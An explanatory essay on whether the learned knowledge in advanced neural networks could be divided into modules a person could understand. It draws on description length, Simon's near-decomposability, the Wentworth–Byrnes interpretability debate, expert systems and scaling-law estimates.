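# Can the Knowledge in an Advanced AI System Be Divided into Modules a Person Could Understand?

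## The written training code and the learned knowledge

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. It takes in numbers that stand for a text, a picture or a board position, multiplies and adds them through many successive layers, and outputs numbers that stand for an answer, such as the next word or the next move. Nearly every AI system that now writes, translates or programs is a network of this kind. People write the training program, which then sets the constants automatically, and those constants hold whatever the finished system knows. A company can therefore have every number in its system and still be unable to explain how the system arrives at an answer. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could ever divide that knowledge into parts a person would understand, or whether it is too large and too tangled.

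### How training sets the numbers

Researchers call the adjustable constants parameters, or weights. A single unit of a network takes several numbers, multiplies each by its own parameter, adds the results and, in a common design, passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. Taken alone, a parameter specifies only how much one number inside the network counts towards another.

*microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gives a complete example in 200 lines of Python code. Its network has 4,192 parameters and learns from about 32,000 first names to predict a name letter by letter. Each prediction has 27 possibilities: the 26 letters and a marker for the start or end of a name.

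The program starts by filling the parameters with small random numbers, so the first predictions give each possibility a chance of about 1 in 27. It then repeatedly picks a name, runs it through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicted. The loss for each letter is −log(p), where p is the probability the network gave that letter, and the program averages these losses over the name. A perfect prediction has a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as p approaches zero.

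Next the program works out a gradient for every parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that one parameter went up slightly. Karpathy illustrates this with two numbers, a = 2 and b = 3, and a result L = a × b + a, which is 8. Raising a by 0.001 raises L by about 0.004, so the gradient for a is 4; the gradient for b is 2. In the real network the sum is much longer, but the chain rule of calculus delivers all 4,192 gradients in one backward pass through it. The program then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next name. This is gradient descent. (Karpathy uses a refinement named Adam, which also takes account of recent gradients.)

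After 1,000 rounds, the loss has fallen from about 3.3 to about 2.37. This means the network now typically gives the right next letter a 1 in 11 chance, up from 1 in 27 at the start. It can also generate new names, such as "karai" and "vialan". Its parameters have come to reflect facts about names that are not written anywhere in the program's code, for instance that q and u go together and that three consonants in a row are rare.

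### What people write and what training adds

Karpathy's code specifies how many parameters there are and where each one enters the calculation, but not their final values. If someone replaces the file of names with a file of city names, the same 200 lines produce a network that has learned the patterns in city names.

The training procedure is everything that people specify before training: the architecture (the layout of the calculation), the objective (here, a low loss), the learning rule and the choice of data. The learned content is what the parameters encode once training ends: facts, skills and habits of inference. The data are hard to place in either category. Karpathy chose the file of names with one line of code, but the file has 32,000 lines, and he did not make up the names in it.

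The same gap appears in networks that do useful work. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, discuss networks that recognise objects in photographs. Fewer than 100 lines of code define such a network, but its learned knowledge is stored in millions of weights. Researchers could inspect every weight, yet in 2019 they still could not explain how the network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording concluded that the code was, for the moment, much easier to understand than the trained network, though they allowed that someone might one day find a compact way to describe the latter. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a similar position at the company, whose staff design the rules of training but not the particular behaviours that emerge. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand*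 (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares the work to gardening. A gardener can grow a tomato plant by planting a seed, watering it and weeding around it, without knowing how the plant works.

Microgpt is a teaching example, and the written part of a commercial system is longer. Its makers filter and mix trillions of word fragments, carefully tune the learning rule and run the training for months on thousands of processors. They then train the network further on curated conversations and on scores for its own answers. Karpathy holds that none of this changes the core algorithm. That seems right, but the scores may come from another AI model, in which case the training is partly steered by learned content that nobody wrote.

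Even so, the two parts differ enormously in scale. A person reading the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model at one a second, day and night, would need about 2,200 years. The largest systems have trillions of parameters, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, and reading a single trillion would take nearly 32,000 years. The newsletter quotes the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who observed that nobody can understand a model of billions of parameters by inspecting them one by one, but that people can learn a good deal from where the model succeeds and fails.

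### Description length

A parameter count measures how much space the learned content takes up, which may be more than it needs, because a short rule can generate a long list of numbers. The standard measure of the space needed is description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that reproduces a thing exactly. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) explains that this measure applies to an individual digital object, with no assumption about the family of objects it came from. That makes it suitable for one particular trained network.

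The first million decimal digits of π look like a record of a million throws of a fair ten-sided die. The two strings are also statistically alike, since according to *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012), all single digits, all pairs and all triples turn up equally often in π too. But a program of a few lines can compute π to any number of places, so the description length of the π string is the length of that program plus about 20 bits to state the number 1,000,000.

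The die throws follow no formula. Each decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so the shortest program for the second string is almost certainly one that contains the whole list, at about 3.3 million bits. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) explains why. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so most strings have no short program. Fewer than one string in a million has a program even 20 bits shorter than the string itself. The choice of programming language hardly matters, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length, and the two measurements can differ by at most that length.

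No general method can compute description length, which makes it hard to apply to a real network. Compression software gives only an upper estimate. An ordinary compressor would find no pattern in the first million digits of π and would need about 3.3 million bits to store them, at least a thousand times the length of their shortest description. So something may have a short description even if software fails to compress it.

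In 1974 the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published a theorem showing that every formal system of mathematics has a threshold for description length. Nobody can prove within the system that a particular string's description length is above the threshold, even though nearly all long strings have description lengths above it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the threshold is often no more than a few thousand bits, whereas the largest AI models hold terabytes. So nobody can strictly prove that a particular large network has no short description, at least if the description may be a program that runs for any length of time. The claim that a network's knowledge is too large to shorten has to rest on weaker evidence, such as how its performance changes when people try to shrink it.

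Performance is a better standard than exact reproduction of the parameters. If Karpathy ran his program again from different random numbers, he would get different parameters that generate names of much the same quality. In the sense that matters for understanding AI, knowledge is irreducibly large if no short description of it keeps the same performance.

A short description may also explain very little. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned only from the rules of its games and from play against itself. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, while the resulting networks are large and play better than any human. The networks still have a short description length, because the rules, the algorithm and a record of the random choices would be enough to rebuild them. A person who has read the rules and the algorithm knows how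 to make such a network, given a great deal of computing, but not why it prefers one move to another. Description length doesn't count the computation needed to turn the rules and algorithm into a network, and that computation produced what a student of AlphaZero's play would want to know.

### Size, separability and comprehensibility

Someone who calls a network's knowledge too complex to understand may be referring to its size, separability, or comprehensibility. Size is the length of the shortest full description. Separability is whether the knowledge divides into modules, which are parts that people can describe and test mostly on their own. They can do so because each part affects the rest only through a limited set of signals. Knowledge without such parts is entangled, and any attempt to describe or change one piece of it alone leads to large errors. Comprehensibility is whether a person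 could grasp each part and how the parts combine.

An encyclopaedia shows that knowledge can be hard to compress and still divide into parts a person can understand. It is huge, and much of it is hard to shorten, because no rule yields the birthplace of a composer or the date of a battle. Yet anyone can read it article by article. An editor can correct the entry on beetles without changing the entry on Brahms, and only a few cross-references connect the two.

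If someone encrypts the whole encyclopaedia as one block, with a cipher that makes every letter of the output depend on the entire text, the description length barely changes, because the cipher and its key add only a little. But a reader without the key cannot pick out the article on beetles, or any other article. If the encyclopaedia instead survives only in a script that nobody has deciphered, its articles are still separate on the page, but nobody can understand them. All three versions are about the same size, so size alone cannot show whether the contents are separable or whether a person could understand them.

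The comparison is limited because a network computes and an encyclopaedia does not. A reader who understands each article in an encyclopaedia has little left to understand about how they combine. A network may draw on many pieces of its learned content at once to produce one answer, with each piece acting on the results of others, so a person could in principle understand every piece and still be unable to follow what they do together. The encyclopaedia shows only that something very large can be readable in parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use experiments to investigate whether trained networks have parts of that sort. They look inside networks for features (patterns of activity that stand for something) and circuits (connected sets of features or units that carry out an identifiable computation).

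According to one of two opposing views, the learned content of an advanced AI system is irreducibly large and entangled, so no collection of parts that people could read and understand would reproduce what the system can do.

According to the other view, people only have to write and understand the training procedure, which is short, and the system learns the rest through training. If so, the amount that an advanced system learns doesn't prevent people from building it on principles they understand.

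## What counts as a module that a person could understand

A person must be able to describe and test a module without looking at the rest of the network, so cutting a network into a thousand pieces of equal size would not produce modules. The usual way to tell a real part from an arbitrary slice still comes from *The Architecture of Complexity*, by the economist Herbert Simon (1962). A real part interacts strongly within itself and weakly with everything else. Simon called a system made of such parts "nearly decomposable".

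### Strong ties within parts, weak ties between them

*Complex systems* (2011) explains that a system is fully decomposable if its behaviour is the sum of what its parts do independently. A hundred clocks on a wall are an example, and nobody would call them complex. In a nearly decomposable system, the parts affect each other, but much less than the pieces inside each part affect one another.

Simon suggested finding the parts of a society by charting who talks to whom and looking for dense clusters. In a company, for example, the accountants talk to one another all day and hear from the sales staff perhaps once a month. Someone studying the accounts office for a day can ignore the sales staff and make almost no error. Over a year the sales staff do matter, but only through the monthly totals they send, so the observer can treat those totals as the interface between the two offices and still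 ignore the details of each sale.

Grouping parts into modules makes a system much easier to understand. Among 1,000 parts there are 499,500 pairs, and in an entangled system any of those pairs might matter. If instead the parts form groups of ten, ten groups form a larger group, and ten larger groups form the whole, there are 111 groupings with 45 pairs in each, or 4,995 pairs in total. A person also never has to consider more than ten things at a time.

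Whether something counts as a module depends on how strongly parts interact, not on where they are. Biologists can find a cell's organelles by sight because each is in one place, but Simon noted that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions over great distances. A neural network consists almost entirely of such wiring, so the units of a module could be scattered through many layers, and looking at neighbouring units would not reveal them.

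It is harder to settle how weak the ties between parts must be. A commentary that shares Simon's title, *The architecture of complexity*, points out that real systems don't nest like Russian dolls and that Simon could only hope the connections cutting across the hierarchy were less important. *Complex systems* gives the example of a business lobby that influences both government policy and a healthcare company's strategy without being part of either. In a network, small omissions could add up. If 100 parts work in sequence and the description of each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 100 descriptions are right together only about 37% of the time.

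Weak ties between parts are also not enough to make a system understandable. A diamond divides cleanly into carbon atoms, but Simon called it a very "flat" hierarchy because an enormous number of atoms are on one level. A diamond is still easy to understand because its atoms are all alike. A network that divided into ten million different modules on a single level would be nearly decomposable, but a person would have to understand all ten million. Separability makes understanding possible, but how much a person can understand also depends on how many parts each level has and how much they differ.

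### The two watchmakers

Simon expected most complex systems to be nearly decomposable, and he explained why with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Each makes watches of about 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them both. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only his work on the unit he is assembling.

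Suppose each step has a 1% chance of being interrupted. Tempus finishes a watch only if he completes 1,000 steps in a row without an interruption, which has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Hora needs runs of only ten steps, and each run succeeds with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.90. He has to complete 111 runs, but he rarely has to repeat one.

Simon calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. That answer is too high by a factor of two. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for a computer engineering course at MIT, gives a corrected version. If p is the chance of an interruption, a watchmaker needs on average T = 1/(1 − p) tries to add one part successfully. Every try at the kth part requires a fresh assembly of the k − 1 parts before it. So the expected number of steps to assemble k parts is

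S(k) = T + T × S(k − 1), with S(0) = 0,

which adds up to S(k) = T × (T^k − 1)/(T − 1). With p = 0.01, Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps for one watch. Hora needs between 10 and 11 steps for each unit and 1,174 for the watch, so he is about 1,973 times as fast. Simon had used the number of parts lost in each interruption where he needed the number lost for each finished unit.

Hora's advantage depends almost entirely on how often the telephone interrupts the work. If the chance of an interruption falls to 0.1%, the same formula gives about 1,720 steps for Tempus and about 1,116 for Hora. If nobody ever calls, building in modules is slower. Tempus needs 1,000 steps, and Hora needs 1,110 because he also has to join the units together.

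### Whether training has a reason to produce modules

The watchmaker story gives no direct reason to expect modules in a trained network, because interrupting gradient descent doesn't make half-finished work fall apart. Each update changes all the parameters a little and leaves a complete network that runs. If the power fails, engineers restart from the last saved copy.

Training may even work against a modular hierarchy. Saltzer lists some drawbacks of hierarchy: it can take more components, it can rule out a needed function, and the right hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones. Training only lowers the loss, unless people add another objective. If tangled connections predict the next word slightly better than a tidy arrangement, gradient descent will move towards them.

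A weaker form of the argument might still hold. Each batch of training examples adjusts the parameters to suit those examples, which can damage what the network learned from earlier ones. Knowledge stored in separate parts would be less exposed to this damage. But the damage is partial and later training can repair it, so the pressure towards modules would be far weaker than the pressure that ruined Tempus.

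Saltzer also distinguishes stability from delegation, another use of hierarchy. A computer at MIT was once named ginger.lcs.mit.edu. One office could not have assigned unique names to 450 million computers, so a central body assigned "edu", whoever managed "edu" assigned "mit", and so on down to a person who could pick "ginger" without asking anyone. Gradient descent doesn't need delegation, because one backward pass calculates the gradient for every parameter.

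*The plan 2023 version*, an online discussion of AI alignment research, gives a different argument, which does not depend on how a system came about. It argues that large systems that act in a directed way need modules in order to control themselves. A human body has 40 trillion cells, each containing tens of millions of proteins, and if everything in it affected everything else, a brain could hardly work out how to move a hand. The argument could also apply to a trained network, which has to coordinate many internal processes to produce one answer. But the argument is only a sketch, and its evidence comes from biology. Theory leaves open whether training produces modules, and only experiments on networks can show whether it does.

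### Laptops and game engines

People who study a system need to delegate, and a laptop is a good example of a system that lets them. Its logic gates make up chips, the chips sit on boards, and the boards make up the machine. The interfaces between these levels are narrow, so a laptop is nearly decomposable by Simon's test. For example, a processor accepts a fixed list of instructions, and someone writing a web browser can rely on that list without knowing how the transistors carry it out.

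Yet probably nobody could explain how a laptop loads a web page all the way down to the individual logic gates. Even explaining how it starts up would take full knowledge of both the hardware and the start-up software. If understanding a machine means that one person can hold all of it in mind, then probably nobody understands laptops.

That standard seems too strict, because the companies that make laptops can predict what a laptop will do, find its faults and design a better one. Their understanding is spread over many people. One engineer knows the memory, another knows the screen, and others know how the larger parts fit together without knowing what is inside each one. They also don't need a perfect account of every part. An engineer can treat rare memory failures as random errors at a known rate and still predict the machine's behaviour well.

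Suppose a system has a billion elementary pieces in groups of ten, and those groups are themselves grouped by tens, up to a single group at the top. The system then has nine levels and 111,111,111 groups. A person who studied one group a minute, day and night, would need about 211 years to study them all. The same person could follow any single path from top to bottom in nine minutes, and a thousand people could cover every group in about 231 working days of eight hours. These figures assume that the system is separable. In an entangled system, each of the thousand people would need to know what the other 999 had found before being able to explain anything.

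Shared understanding also fails when a description of an interface leaves something out. A programmer may know every instruction a processor accepts and still be puzzled when a program runs slowly on a hot day. The processor slows down to avoid overheating, and the list of instructions does not mention temperature. Someone else in the company knows this about a laptop, but there may be nobody who knows the equivalent facts about a trained network.

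Unity, software that many studios use to make video games, is a similar case without any hardware. It amounts to a configurable model of the physical world. One part works out how objects move and collide, then passes their positions to another part that draws them. A lighting specialist can work without reading the collision code. Each part has someone who understands it, though no single person understands all of Unity.

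So a system can be too large for one person to understand and still be comprehensible to a group. Laptops and Unity aren't evidence that a trained network is like this, because people designed them and chose the interfaces partly to divide up the work. With a trained network, people have to work out the structure without a designer's plan. Engineers could try to build a network module by module, checking each one before adding the next, but they would lose some of the advantages of training everything together.

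### What labels contribute

Designers also name the parts they make, and those names may help a reader understand a system more than its design does. The alignment researcher John Wentworth made this argument in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). He begins with a small diagram in the style of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematics of cause and effect. Arrows run from the season to the sprinkler and to the rain, from both of those to a wet pavement, and from the wet pavement to a slippery one. The diagram is easy to follow, and a computer can use it to calculate the probability that the sprinkler was on, given that the pavement is wet.

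But the computer doesn't use the words. If someone replaced "season", "sprinkler" and "rain" with random strings of letters, every calculation would give the same result. The same arrows would also fit a different subject. For example, the season affects how warm a woman's bedroom is and how much she exercises, both of those affect how well she sleeps, and her sleep affects how much work she does the next day.

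Wentworth holds that interpretability is exactly the problem of matching the symbols inside a model to things in the world. If researchers run tests and find a unit in a neural network that responds reliably to trees, they have learned what that unit means. A node labeled "tree" in a diagram needs the same kind of test, because the label doesn't prove that the node tracks trees. He later extended the point to ordinary software, where variables often stop matching their names. For example, after a careless edit, a variable called "total price" may hold the price before tax. Many common bugs are of this sort.

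Steven Byrnes, who also works on alignment, reviewed Wentworth's essay and thought its argument was true and important but its title was too strong. He imagined a task for which a network needs N unlabelled parameters and a probabilistic model needs M. The probabilistic model is plainly easier to interpret if M is 5 and N is 5,000. But if M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, he argued, nobody can understand either model, so calling one more interpretable is misleading.

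The pavement diagram itself supports Byrnes. Suppose a reader has the five names but does not know which belongs to which node. Only two of the 120 possible assignments agree with the arrows, because only "sprinkler" and "rain" could change places. The reader could tell those two nodes apart by checking which is more common in summer. With 20 nodes there would be more than two billion billion assignments. The arrows would rule out most of them, but the reader would have to know far more about the subject to see which. And a reader without the five names could not tell from the arrows whether the diagram was about pavements or sleep, which is Wentworth's point.

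Others replied that understanding a model takes more than knowing what its symbols stand for. A person can trace how an unlabelled diagram gets from its inputs to its answer, or recognise a standard piece of mathematics by its form. There is also a known method for drawing conclusions from a diagram of causes, whereas researchers studying a network have to discover both the method and the knowledge. Wentworth answered that this compares a network with a diagram plus a method, and that a network and a diagram on their own are both just circuits. That is fair, but people who use such diagrams do have the method, which saves them a good deal of work.

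Removing the labels doesn't change the diagram's size or how separable it is, but the reader can no longer understand it. How hard it is to recover that understanding depends on the number of nodes. Trained networks have no labels inside, so even after finding their modules, someone would still have to work out what each one was about.

### Knowledge written as programs

Storing an AI system's knowledge in a form that people already know how to read might avoid the problem. Probabilistic programming is the leading candidate. Staton (2025) defines it as writing statistical models by writing programs, and mentions uses ranging from Covid-19 to the Large Hadron Collider. One introductory example is an opinion poll that splits 51 to 49. The programmer writes one line for the range of possible levels of support and another for how a poll samples voters, and the computer uses the result to infer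 how likely each level of support is. If every level was equally likely beforehand, the candidate with 51 votes out of 100 has about a 58% chance of actually being ahead. A reader can check and dispute each line of such a program.

In the discussion beneath Wentworth's essay, a researcher in probabilistic programming argued that knowledge of the whole world could largely take this form. Existing systems that learn programs tend to have a readable structure because people choose the building blocks. One learns handwritten characters as short programs for drawing them. Another describes a series of measurements with a small program that shows a reader whether the series has a trend, a repeating cycle or a sudden change. Language models could help with the missing names, since they can already help to restore meaningful names to obscure code. The researcher accepted that readability might reduce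 performance somewhat in tasks like spotting low-level visual patterns, but doubted that it would for things with a clear structure, such as furniture.

Byrnes readily accepted the handwriting example, but he worried about what would happen as people worked up to a model that knows everything from the usual colour of tyres, to the American custom against wearing white after Labor Day, to which inequality to try on a certain kind of mathematics problem. Such a model might be a billion times more complicated. He also couldn't see how anyone would automatically attach English labels to the intuitions that the physicist Edward Witten uses in thinking about mathematics, or that Martin Luther King used in writing a speech.

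In reply, the defender of programs pointed to existing large models that people can read: Unity, Pixar's RenderMan, which models how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz, which simulates the spread of epidemics across the world. All are too complex for any one person, yet the defender considered them both more interpretable and more useful than learned neural models. Byrnes agreed that these examples refuted a slogan from the discussion, that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. He offered a narrower claim, that such a model is too simple to be sufficient for artificial general intelligence.

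The examples support the defender less than they seem to. RenderMan contains the laws of optics, which are few and apply everywhere, but artists have to supply every table and cup in a kitchen. Studios that use Unity likewise have to supply their own characters and places. These programs are readable models of general rules, while Byrnes's list is mostly particular facts and customs, which don't follow from general rules and which a general intelligence would need in huge numbers. Their number alone doesn't prove him right, since an encyclopaedia holds a great many particular facts and remains readable. His case is stronger for skills and intuitions, because it isn't obvious what a readable entry for one would look like.

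In a later discussion, Byrnes's opponent mentioned a small network that does modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) in a roundabout way, when one line of ordinary code would do. Byrnes thought this example unrepresentative, because that line of code has no unlabelled parameters, and he thought no general intelligence could manage real tasks without some. He illustrated his doubt by comparing two systems that recognise objects in pictures, a network with 100 million weights and a program of 5 million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names. He said the program was obviously less inscrutable, but not by much.

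Reading one item a second, day and night, a person would need a little over three years for the weights and 58 days for the program. The program is much quicker to read, and a line of code is usually more informative than a weight. Byrnes's opponent added that people can prove things about code and can automatically rewrite it in a clearer form that does the same job. Byrnes replied that the rewritten code would be less inscrutable, but still inscrutable. People can easily recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object, so no program that does this could be very short.

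The comparison leaves out how the 5 million lines fit together, which matters more than the total by Simon's test. If the program has 50,000 functions of 100 lines each, and every function uses only the few values it receives, a reader can work out what one function does and give it a sensible name. But if every function can read and change any of the million variables, the program is as entangled as any network, so writing knowledge as code doesn't by itself make it separable. Human programmers keep their functions apart because they have to read them later. An automatic process that writes code would do the same only if someone set it up to.

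Still, two descriptions of the same system can differ greatly in how hard they are to follow. *Chapter 8*, a set of course notes from the University of Colorado, sums up part of Simon's paper by observing that there is no conservation law for complexity. Although a list of weights is unreadable, there could still be a readable description of the same knowledge, but someone would have to find it.

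### Knowledge written by hand

AI researchers once tried to avoid the problem by writing the knowledge themselves. In the 1980s the dominant approach was the expert system. Engineers interviewed specialists such as doctors, turned what they heard into rules of the form "if this, then that", and had computers apply the rules (Cheng, 2026, *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*). The method worked in some narrow fields but failed as a route to general AI.

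Cyc was the most ambitious project of this kind. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to give computers common sense, meaning facts so obvious that encyclopaedias leave them out, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. Over about four decades, his staff put in well over a thousand person-years and entered tens of millions of statements in a formal language. Cyc had some specialised uses. Lenat had hoped that it would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading, but it never reached that point.

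A trained reader could look up any statement in Cyc and understand it, so the individual pieces remained comprehensible despite the system's size. But Cyc did not perform well. One possible explanation is that tens of millions of statements were too few, and that people write too slowly to produce enough. Another is that people cannot write down the kind of knowledge that matters most.

Cheng favours the last of these and connects it with the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell". Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. An expert can use it but cannot fully put it into words, so an engineer can never collect it by taking notes. Cheng illustrates this with Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*. His best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the thickness and wear of the blade, the gap between the bones, the direction of the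 muscle, the force he applies and the particular ox. The right value for each depends on all the others.

That is a good description of entangled knowledge. If each of those seven conditions had only ten possible settings, a complete rule book would need ten million entries. But a one-line formula can also be a readable description of how seven quantities depend on each other, even if every quantity affects every other one. And when an expert can't describe a skill, someone else may be able to. Most cyclists don't know how they stay upright, yet physicists can write down equations for it. Polanyi's point explains why interviews failed, but it doesn't show that the knowledge has no readable description.

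Cheng draws a much stronger conclusion, that the valuable abilities of large language models are exactly the ones no set of readable rules could fully capture. Cheng argues by contradiction. If a complete set of readable rules described everything such a model does, that set would be equivalent to an expert system. But expert systems have historically been weaker than language models, so no such set can exist.

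The appeal to history is flawed because the expert systems that failed were written by people, who could include only what they could put into words in the time they had. A set of rules that researchers extracted from a trained network might be thousands of times larger and contain things no specialist ever said, so the record of the 1980s is no evidence of how well it would work. Cheng also concedes that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every case, but objects that nobody could produce one in practice. The claim is then about size and labour, and automatic methods might change both.

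### Attempts to learn readable programs

Some researchers now want to combine the two approaches by letting a computer do the learning but requiring that the result be code people can read. *Research Agenda* (2025), the most ambitious of these plans, proposes an automatic process that would produce a complete model of the world in a symbolic language, arranged from the general to the particular. Reading the model would be hard, but it would be like studying a vast piece of software and a new physics textbook at the same time, and people know how to do both.

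The plan starts from how people cope with a small working memory. They understand a body through its organs, the organs through their tissues, and the tissues through their cells, so that each step is simple once they have taken the one before. The author infers that the world itself must have this layered structure, or the method would not work. The author also expects the shortest full description of the world to be layered, because a layered description states anything that many small parts have in common only once, at a higher level. If people measure length in a language they can read, such as Python, then a search for the shortest description should produce readable code. Including a neural network would make the program much longer, since it would have to list every parameter separately.

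Earlier attempts to learn symbolic programs mostly failed. The author's explanation is that it is very hard to find the right program through a series of small improvements, and that attempts to make the search easier tend to produce something like a neural network. The plan therefore requires only the final product to be symbolic and leaves open how the computer produces it.

As of September 2025 this was a proposal without results. The author considered the theory well developed for the first of its three main problems, learning a higher-level concept from many examples of the things beneath it. There was an idea but no mathematics yet for the second, recognising a familiar pattern in unfamiliar data. Almost no work had been done on the third, sorting raw data so that either of the other two could begin. The author still thought three to five years might be enough.

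The weakest part of the plan is its assumption that shorter programs are easier to read. AlphaZero's short description explains none of its moves, and a search for only the shortest program might produce something similar for the world, a short program that generates the knowledge after an immense calculation but doesn't show any of it in the code. A limit on running time would help, but it would also allow longer programs, and the shortest of those need not be the easiest to read. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code produce programs that other programmers struggle to follow. The author expects some of this and thinks practical adjustments could fix it.

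The plan also treats the human mind as proof that a powerful model of the world can be readable, since people seem able to read their own. If Polanyi was right, they can read only part of it. The author concedes that people may grasp some of their concepts only by intuition, but argues that a model we could understand as well as our own minds would be good enough. That may be true for many purposes, but it is a lower standard than the one engineers meet with a laptop, where someone can explain how each part works.

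More modest work on probabilistic programming has produced software that people use. According to NII (2026), a Japanese research institute, programs written on the newer platforms need about a twentieth as many lines as expert handwritten code and run at least as fast. NII also suggests that this approach might scale up more efficiently and controllably than large neural models. These are a project's claims about its own tools, and the twentyfold reduction is relative to other handwritten programs. If the same reduction applied to Byrnes's 5 million lines, 250,000 would remain, which a team of programmers could read. But nobody has yet shown that a program of that length can match a large network at recognising everyday objects, let alone at the range of things a language model can do.

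## The argument that the knowledge is too large to reduce

The case that nobody could read an advanced system's knowledge in parts draws on two short texts from 2019. Lillicrap and Kording argue from the amount of information that such a system needs, and Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues from the history of AI. Neither text sets out the case step by step, but it comes to five premises:

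1. The world holds a great deal of detail that follows from no short rule.
2. A generally competent system needs that detail.
3. Any system with the same competence therefore has a long description.
4. A person can understand only what is short, or what divides into short parts.
5. The knowledge in such a system does not divide into short parts.

Anyone who accepts all five claims has to accept that no person could understand the knowledge. The claims about detail, competence and description length are about the size of the knowledge, and another is about what people can understand. The remaining claim, that the knowledge doesn't divide into modules, needs evidence of its own.

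### Detail that follows from no short rule

Lillicrap and Kording explain compressible knowledge with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows just three rules, in order of importance, will never lose. Nobody knows a list like that for Go, in which two players surround territory with stones on a large board. A player who has learned any short list of Go rules would still improve considerably by learning the missing ones. Lillicrap and Kording call the rules of good play heavy-tailed, meaning that the many minor ones add up to a large share of the total. People have long written instructional books on Go, but the books have mostly failed to capture strong play.

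Part of their explanation is the number of possible games. Even with only 100 plausible moves at each of 800 turns, there would be 10^1600 games. If each fact ruled out half of the remaining games, someone would need about 5,300 facts to narrow them down to one. But the number of games is a poor guide to how much a player has to know. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from piles, and adding piles increases the number of possible games without limit. One line of binary arithmetic still gives a winning move in every position where one exists.

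Go also has a short complete description. A program that tried every continuation to the end of the game would play perfectly and fit on a page, but no computer could finish running it. Players need the long list of rules only because their time is limited. Similarly, AlphaZero learned content that Finzi and colleagues put at megabytes, none of it from observing the outside world.

Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells, each either on or off, would look after 48 steps, given the starting row. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and the states of its two neighbours. Every such rule can be written in the same eight bits of space, but how well the models learned depended on the rule. With rule 15, they soon predicted almost perfectly. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving as training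 went on and learned a lot of structure.

So the premise should be amended to say that a short description can fail either because no short rule generates the detail or because the rule would take too long to apply. This version is easier to defend, since it covers Go as well as history and geography. But people may still be able to understand detail that comes from a slow calculation. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells with similarly simple rules, recognisable objects appear that move and interact in predictable ways, so an observer who can't compute every cell can follow the objects instead.

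Lillicrap and Kording's other example is the balloon, where the detail does come from the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. Nobody is born knowing this or could work it out from general principles. They add that people recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and know more than a few bytes about each, possibly megabytes. The total is 300 kilobytes at ten bytes per category and 30 gigabytes at a megabyte. The estimate supports the claim that the list is long, but its length is uncertain by a factor of 100,000.

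Their figure for language, more than a megabyte, has a firmer basis. It comes from *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019), which combines rough estimates of what an average English-speaking adult has learned. The best guess is 12.5 million bits, of which 12 million are word meanings. The 12 million figure assumes that a person knows 40,000 words and idioms, that meanings vary along 300 independent dimensions, and that learning a word supplies about one bit on each dimension.

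If the dimensions overlap, 12 million is too high. Mollica and Piantadosi therefore also considered a child born knowing all 40,000 meanings, who only has to learn which word goes with which meaning. There are 40,000! possible pairings (40,000 × 39,999 × 39,998 and so on down to 1), and identifying the right one takes about 554,000 bits. Even with this assumption, which favours a small answer, the words of a language carry a lot of information that no rule supplies.

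### How much of the detail a competent system needs

A system might ignore most of this detail and still do almost as well, depending on how quickly its errors shrink as it learns more. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer a way to calculate this rate in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a network learns in separate pieces, each a fact or a skill, which they call quanta. In their model, the network either has a piece or lacks it, and it learns the most useful pieces first.

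They then suppose that usefulness follows a power law. The kth most useful piece helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive number that they estimate from data. If each prediction depends on one piece, and every piece lowers the loss equally on the predictions it helps, then the loss that remains after n pieces comes from all the pieces beyond the nth. Adding those up gives

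remaining loss ∝ n^−α,

on top of a minimum that no amount of learning removes.

If α is 0.1, halving the remaining loss takes 2^(1/0.1) = 2^10, or 1,024, times as many pieces. A system with a thousand rules would need about a million to halve its error, and about a billion to halve it again. By the same formula, about 47% of predictions depend on a piece outside the top thousand, and about 24% depend on one outside the top million. If α were 1, doubling the number of rules would halve the error, and a short rule book would be enough for nearly all predictions.

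Real language models have even longer tails than this example. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083 in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, and cite earlier work that found 0.076. At those values, halving the error takes about 4,200 and 9,100 times as many pieces, respectively. They inferred α from how loss falls as models get larger, assuming that every piece takes up the same number of parameters. They left the largest of their seven models out of the fit because it departed from the trend.

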